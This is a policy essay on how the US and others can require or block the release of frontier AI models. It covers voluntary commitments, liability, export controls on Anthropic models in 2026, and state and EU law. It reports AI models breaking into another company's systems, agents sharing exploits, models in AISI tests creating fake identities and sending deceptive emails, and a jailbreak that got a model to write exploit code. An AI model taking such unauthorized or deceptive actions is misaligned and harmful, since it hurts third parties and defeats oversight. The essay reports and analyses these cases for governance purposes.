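Model weights are more like a virus sample than a scientific paper in that they work even if their owner doesn't understand them. A paper has an effect only when someone reads it, understands it and carries out the steps. Hardly anyone learns anything from reading the billions of numbers in a weights file, and people want the file for what it can do when they run it. But weights can be sent electronically, as a paper can, without a freezer or a courier.

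The select agent rules already cover something between a live virus and written information about it. The DNA or RNA of certain viruses is itself a select agent, so a laboratory needs government authorization to possess it even if it has no live virus. When the advisory board studied the rules in 2006, the rules covered only the genomes that scientists could most readily turn into the corresponding virus. They don't cover the same sequence printed in a journal. Roughly, the rules depend on how much more work someone would have to do to cause harm with what they possess.

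By that standard, the answer depends on what the model can do. A model that can break into computers by itself is close to a sample, because its owner has to do little more than choose a target. A model that explains virology is closer to a good textbook with a tutor, because the user still has to get materials and make the laboratory work succeed. As AI agents and automated laboratories take over more of that work, such a model will become more like a sample.

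Controls on samples work largely because officials can find the laboratories and check the people in them. Before release, a few companies hold a model's weights, so a law could similarly require registration, background checks and approval before anyone transferred a copy. After publication, these controls would be useless because anyone could have a copy.

The US government has mostly avoided controlling biological information. The July 2026 policy lets scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves certain foreign entities, and restricts funding only when they propose to make one. Under the policy, the government asks journals to consider extra review, but nobody can veto publication. This restraint makes sense as long as attackers need materials that suppliers can refuse to sell.

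Universal DNA screening would weaken the case for withholding AI models over biological risks, but not eliminate it, because no screening system catches everything and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Screening would also protect against people who use models that are already public, or no AI at all. Hacking has no similar checkpoint, because an attacker needs a computer and an internet connection and doesn't have to place an order that someone could review.

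## Are voluntary commitments enough?

DNA suppliers that screened their orders voluntarily had to compete with suppliers that didn't. AI developers have the same problem when they promise to test a model or hold it back while no law requires their rivals to do the same. Such promises still make up most of federal policy on frontier AI.

### What a voluntary system does well

In 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, approved of the approach because companies and officials can agree on and revise voluntary commitments much faster than Congress can pass a law. Castro, writing for the same group in May 2026, compares AI models, which companies often develop in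 months, with new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years. Under a voluntary system, a developer doesn't have to wait for busy testers before releasing its model.

Castro also thinks partnering with developers is more constructive than requiring them to get approval. Most leading developers already let the government test their models, and Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money for this testing. Voluntary testing may make companies more candid, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to disclose only what it must.

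The hacking incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI's researchers then explained at a security conference how the AI agents had left notes for one another and shared partial exploits (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). But the company was apparently less open about its own decisions. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier.

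Voluntary testers can also change their methods quickly. In July, Britain's AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Nolan, AISI is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behavior earlier. A law that listed the required tests in detail would be harder to update, but Congress could require testing and let an agency choose the tests. The need for flexibility therefore doesn't mean that testing has to be voluntary.

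### Why a company might break its promise

Developers are most likely to walk away from voluntary review, as Sexton warns they can, when testing would let a rival get ahead.

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either spend a month testing it or skip the tests. Each cell shows A's profit first and B's second, and the numbers are invented.

| | B tests | B skips |
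|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B tests, A earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and the same is true of B. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had tested.

A company always gains 2 units by skipping testing, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 units would make testing the better choice. If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 8 units.

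Companies can sometimes keep such a bargain without a law, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, but stops for good once the other skips. A company that skips gains 2 units now and loses 3 in every later round. If it values each round d times as much as the one before, the future loss is worth

3d / (1 − d)

This is more than 2 when d is above 0.4, so a company that cares enough about future releases would keep its promise. A company that expects the next model to decide the race might not. The bargain also fails if the companies can't see whether their rivals really tested.

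Testing may also pay for itself. If customers would pay a company 3 units more for a tested model, both companies would test without any penalty. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safety documentation can be a competitive advantage. It also says that AI companies' secrecy makes safety claims difficult to check, and customers are unlikely to pay extra for tests they can't verify.

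### The companies' own frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, their commitments included setting thresholds for intolerable risk and potentially halting development if they couldn't stay below them. The newsletter describes such policies as useful as one layer of defense but not sufficient.

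Many companies kept their promise to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had frameworks to show in Paris in February 2025, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. But each company wrote its own rules. The text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* also lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. A clause quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lets them withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they are supposed to share more with governments and other trusted parties.

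In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of whether its rivals did. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November cites that decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Of the promises in the payoff table, a unilateral pause puts a company at the greatest disadvantage, because the company that keeps it gets 3 while its rival gets 10.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. A company can therefore choose caution without a legal duty, even to its own disadvantage. But forecasters at the AI Futures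 Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and Anthropic could still reverse these decisions.

### Agreements with the government

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps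 testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

The public has little way to check test results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that in November CAISI had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. Its staff had also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses the center's new name, CAISSI. When results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or whether politics affected the decision, though the test can still be useful because the developer can fix what the testers find.

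The June executive order added a separate channel for reviewing new models. Some officials wanted to make review mandatory, but David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, helped keep it voluntary and limit it to 30 days, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed up to 90 days.

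Under the executive order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as "covered", give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order doesn't require a license or a safety test. A developer that refuses to take part therefore breaks no rule in the order. Under its general provisions, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that does take part can't use it to sue over unfair treatment.

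The order called for a more detailed framework within 60 days. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished one, but didn't disclose the document, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though officials haven't clearly defined either term. It appears to exclude open-weight models.

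The model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment during the review, with limited access even for the developer's own employees. This would reduce the risk from internal use and go further than many formal proposals.

Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, which these developers don't know how to get. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy itself: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

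### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, identify as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, lists its four parts:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
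- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives their reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute post, Londoño (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways. The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

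The companies added dates in December. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

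| Commitment | What the company promises | What happens if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Its own safety framework | To compare severe risks with thresholds it chose | Public criticism, though it may revise the framework if it explains why |
| CAISI agreement | To let the government test models before and after release | No publicly known penalty, and the company may withdraw |
| June order and August framework | To offer a covered model for review for up to 30 days | No penalty in the order; the framework is unpublished |
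| September accord | To set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | No announced penalty |

Z.ai's short hold on GLM-5.3 fits this pattern too, since nobody had the power to make the company wait the full two weeks.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary standard can still matter in court. American negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and Kierans and colleagues argue that judges could use voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, to help decide what is reasonable. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

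The same reasoning could apply to a developer that skipped a test. Suppose a $2 million test would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. The test would prevent $5 million of expected harm, more than its cost, so a court could find it unreasonable to skip the test even if every other developer had skipped it. The victim's case would be easier if most rivals had run the test.

But a standard is usually only evidence of what was reasonable. The victim must still show that the missing test would have prevented the harm, and a judgment may come years after the release. Londoño also asks, in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government had cleared its model. The June order grants no immunity, but the company would probably argue that the clearance showed it had been careful, and a jury would struggle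 to judge a review whose standards were secret.

A government agency can also write a standard into its contracts to buy AI. If a company then skipped a required audit, the agency could end the contract or refuse to pay. Castro expects that the administration might impose constraints this way, since many frontier developers have government contracts, but warns that developers wouldn't know how far the administration's influence extended. Like the funding conditions on DNA screening, contract terms wouldn't bind a company that receives no federal money.

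Insurers could charge less to companies that follow a standard. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that well-documented safety practices can reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and make insurance easier to get. This works only if insurers can tell whether a company is operating safely or just keeping good records. Before the Fukushima disaster, according to the same paper, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking serious safety problems.

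Disclosure duties make false promises riskier, because customers and investors can sue a company that lies about the safety practices it has to publish. Duball reports that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, already warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a disclosure duty alone doesn't require good practices, so a company that promises very little, and is truthful about it, can still release a dangerous model.

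### Can liability cover a catastrophe?

Liability works reasonably well when the developer can pay. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the prospect of damages gives other developers a reason to secure their tests. Suppose another month of testing costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack by 5 percentage points. The testing prevents $100 million in expected harm, so a developer that expected to pay for the attack would choose to test.

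Now suppose that the possible harm is $1 trillion, the developer has $50 billion in assets, and the same month of testing reduces the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000. Testing still saves the public an expected $100 million, twice the test's $50 million cost. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so testing saves it only an expected $5 million. It would skip the test even if it were certain to lose a lawsuit over the disaster.

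Compulsory insurance could correct this only if it covered enough of the harm and insurers charged less to developers that tested. In this example, the developer and its insurers would need to be able to pay more than $500 billion between them. Insurers may be unwilling to sell that much cover for a risk with no track record.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. Kierans and colleagues suggest tying a similar cap for AI to certified safety practices, which would encourage companies to seek certification. A cap can get victims paid quickly, but it doesn't make an accident less severe. American nuclear plants also need a license to operate, so their record doesn't show that insurance could replace approval.

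### Licensing by threat

Voluntary promises may be less weak if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. Even before the June order, sources at AI companies said they needed to work with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, and OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news".

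The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees these steps as de facto licensing. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The libertarian Cato Institute considers the informal system worse than FDA-style approval. It objects that the industry had no public standard for a safe model and no warning that export controls were possible, and that the government published no expert evaluation to justify the controls.

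Both groups are right that safeguards are missing. A formal system would normally include a published standard, written reasons and a way to appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

The claim that companies bear all the burdens of licensing is less convincing. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, on July 9, whereas an FDA review takes six to ten months. The evidence also doesn't show that every developer cooperates out of fear. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and it might have done so anyway. Uncertainty is probably the heavier burden, because a company can plan for a 30-day review but not for an order that may arrive after launch for reasons it can't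 predict.

Threats could in principle solve the problem in the payoff table if the penalty is large enough to make skipping the tests a bad choice and falls on the companies that skip them. But Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test its model and had received assurances that the model was safe. According to Sexton, the directive came after another company reported a jailbreak to officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations. If testing doesn't protect a company from punishment, the threat gives it less reason to test and more reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

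## What can the US government block under the powers it already has?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable AI models offline with a letter. Congress had passed no law on approving frontier models, so the department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies send abroad. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

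### The Fable and Mythos order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public. It blocked requests that looked like hacking and passed them to an older model. Only its safeguards kept ordinary users from Mythos 5's abilities.

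Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

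The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account of the government's side, as summarized by Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly resorted to export controls when it refused.

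According to Anthropic, the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that had turned up minor, already known flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight reproduced the exploit code. If those tests were sound, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have reasonably worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others.

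Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report of this from a single source. Anthropic says nobody raised the concern with the company.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met with Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let about 100 approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

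On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also announced that it would:

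- give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards
- report significant jailbreaks quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic described these as commitments that built on earlier cooperation, not as license conditions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company's planned share sale gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown.

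On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned.

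If Legion had continued, the judge might have dismissed the case as moot, since courts decide only live disputes. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed an arms exporter's case on that ground after the State Department ended its policy of denying the company's license applications. But the government can't always end a case by backing down. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over being put on the No Fly List, even though the government had since removed him, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back.

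### From the statute to the prompt

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. described the department's main powers under the Act. The department can list controlled items, list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and restrict exports.

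The department usually sets these controls in published rules. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

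Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Those agencies would presumably want a model that finds software flaws, but their interest does little to explain why a paralegal in Canada needed a license.

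The other ground was a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House members from each party asked whether the department had followed the statute's steps for identifying such a technology, which include public notice and consultation with other agencies.

Even if the models were controlled technology, Anthropic needed a license only if it was exporting them. An export normally crosses a border, but under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. If an Indian engineer reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, this counts as an export to India.

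The hardest legal question is whether answering a prompt "releases" a model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely wasn't an export.

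The government's best reply is that competitors can distill a hosted model, so access gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule still doesn't cover object code. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a program.

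### Weights, outputs and access

Whether the legal framework applies depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers the framework "facially plausible" but, like the Harvard essay, doubts that remote use of a model is an export.

| What the government controls | Who needs a license | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, before sending the file abroad or giving foreign staff access to it | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
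| Outputs | The developer, before giving foreign users certain kinds of answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information necessary to make or use a controlled item |
| Access | The developer, before letting any foreign user ask anything | Poorly, because the department has long treated remote use as a service |

A control that covered only Fable's weights wouldn't have taken the model away from the public, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have fixed the safeguards.

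Controlling the models' outputs would more directly address what officials seemed to fear. The regulations define "technology" broadly enough that instructions for using a controlled hacking tool might count. But the June letter named the models rather than any kind of output, and it didn't identify a controlled item that the outputs would help someone make or use. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis.

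The access theory would have been the weakest in court. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. As Mayer Brown notes, this suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce didn't already have that power, though some may just have wanted to remove doubt. A narrower order would have been easier to defend, such as one requiring a license only for users in the countries that the military intelligence regulation covers.

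Export law is also poorly suited to open weights, because the regulations exempt published software. The Harvard essay suggests this exemption as a defense for Anthropic, but it seems a bad fit for a hosted model whose weights were never public, and it fits an open-weight model much better. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list, but only for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to the abstract from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls.

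The government never enforced that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change removed the listed control on model weights. The new rule covers remote access to chips. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The chips themselves are the export, so the department doesn't have to argue that remote access is one. That approach wouldn't work for a model that stays on American servers.

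### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. It first showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it then limited the launch to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

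OpenAI described the government's action as a request rather than an order, so the government didn't have to identify a statute, and customers would have had no license requirement to challenge in court. But the Anthropic order was still in force for Fable, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that confusion over the order influenced how other companies approached similar releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the administration for a codified review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

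### Other powers

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI reviewed the powers that the government might use to track or license AI without a new statute. They deliberately included some long shots. These are the ones most relevant to blocking a release:

| Power | What it allows | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, as judged in 2024 |
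|---|---|---|
| Export controls | License requirements for exports, including software and data | Already in use; likely to grow |
| Emergency economic powers | Broad sanctions during a declared emergency | Already in use; may grow |
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from industry and giving priority to defense contracts | Reasonably likely |
| Federal funding conditions | Rules for companies that accept government contracts | Reasonably likely |
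| Consumer protection law | Action against unfair or deceptive business practices | Unlikely for licensing |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the most powerful of these after export controls. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. US sanctions on Russia under the act already cover some cloud services. Using the act this way avoids the argument over what counts as a release. But Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably count as such materials.

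In 2020, Trump used IEEPA to try to ban the video app TikTok, but federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the law exempts informational materials, which users share on the app. Congress had to pass a specific law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban. A model that writes exploits is less like informational material than a TikTok video is, so the government might do better in an AI case, but it can't count on winning.

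The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting information than to stopping a release. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their training runs and safety tests. Critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues consider that objection dubious when applied to reporting requirements, but it is much stronger against an order not to release a product. Congress had renewed the act only until September 2025, so any use of its temporary powers since then depends on a further extension.

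The government can also refuse to buy from a company. The Pentagon did this when it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked parts of the designation, and the government appealed. A purchasing ban can be very expensive for a developer, but it doesn't stop the public from using the model.

### The major questions doctrine

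Agencies sometimes claim large new powers under old statutes. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the major questions doctrine requires it to show that Congress clearly granted that power, not just that the statute can plausibly be read that way.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had usually taken to mean cleaner equipment at each power plant. In 2015 it read the phrase to include shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court rejected that reading 6–3, partly because Congress had considered similar programs and declined to pass them. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the same majority struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a law that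 let officials "waive or modify" loan rules during emergencies.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to national security in its February 2026 decision on emergency tariffs, *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had imposed worldwide tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports. The Court held 6–3 that this power doesn't include imposing tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

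The tariff decision doesn't prevent a president from using IEEPA to ban transactions, because the act explicitly mentions prohibiting them. The major questions doctrine would not necessarily have defeated the June letter either, since the letter concerned two models from one company. Commerce could argue that it has always restricted dangerous exports one company at a time.

A permanent rule requiring every frontier developer to get a license before release would be very different. It would govern an industry in which a single company was worth nearly $1 trillion, and would rest on a statute that doesn't mention AI models. Congress is also debating several bills that would create this licensing power, so a court could easily conclude that Congress hasn't granted it yet.

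### Fair procedure and access to the courts

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests.

The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them for national security reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret.

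Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have argued that a letter without reasons wasn't enough. The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to export, and that it may act first in an emergency and hear objections afterward. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize rotten poultry from a cold storage company without a hearing, because the owner could sue later. Each week without written evidence would probably have made the order against Anthropic harder to defend. The company's meetings with officials three days later would have helped the government, but they were a poor substitute for a chance to answer a written case.

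Suing later is also unusually difficult in export cases. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department clearly exceeded its powers. FedEx made the second argument against the rules on shippers and lost on appeal in 2022. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass." The department could therefore have won in court even if the Harvard essay's reading of "release" is better.

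### Why a standing regime probably needs a statute

Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing powers were enough for comprehensive oversight of AI hardware, training and distribution, and their short answer was "no". The events of 2026 mostly support that answer. The government showed that it could remove a hosted model within hours, but this was partly because Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users. A developer that checked passports and residence papers could obey the same order by blocking foreign users, including Canadian hospitals, and keep serving Americans, including criminals.

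Existing law also doesn't require developers to submit models for testing before release, and it doesn't set a deadline for the government to respond. A president could try to add these duties by sending every developer an "is informed" letter and making approval a condition for a license. This would make the major questions problem much worse, and it still wouldn't clearly cover published weights or releases limited to Americans.

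Export controls could still be useful in an emergency, especially for keeping a model's weights away from foreign intelligence agencies. They would be easier to defend if the department published its criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could add a technical description of the models that concern it to an existing category for newly controlled items, so that developers would know in advance whether they needed a license. But even a well-drafted export rule would only control who abroad may have a model, and wouldn't require the model to be safe before its release at home.

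## What do current laws and bills require before release?

Most laws on frontier AI make developers publish information about a model but let them decide whether to release it. The European Union also requires them to test their models and reduce the risks. China can keep a chatbot off the market, though mostly because of how it answers political questions. No American statute makes a developer wait for an official's approval, but three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would let the government block a dangerous model.

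### What the states require

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. It would also have required outside audits, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. But developers would still have judged the risk of their own models without needing an official's approval, and the state could have sued those that judged badly.

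Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

The next year Newsom signed SB 53, which kept a size threshold and dropped the ban. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue threshold.

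New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature's 2025 version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before the law was final. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

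*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this approach, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks, as an emerging consensus. The laws can hold a developer to its promises, but the developer chooses what to promise. A developer that promised not to release a certain kind of model would break the law by releasing one.

### What the European Union requires

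The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the EU threshold, which may be before training ends. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights from theft, and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

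The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. A voluntary code of practice asks companies to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the launch, and to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable.

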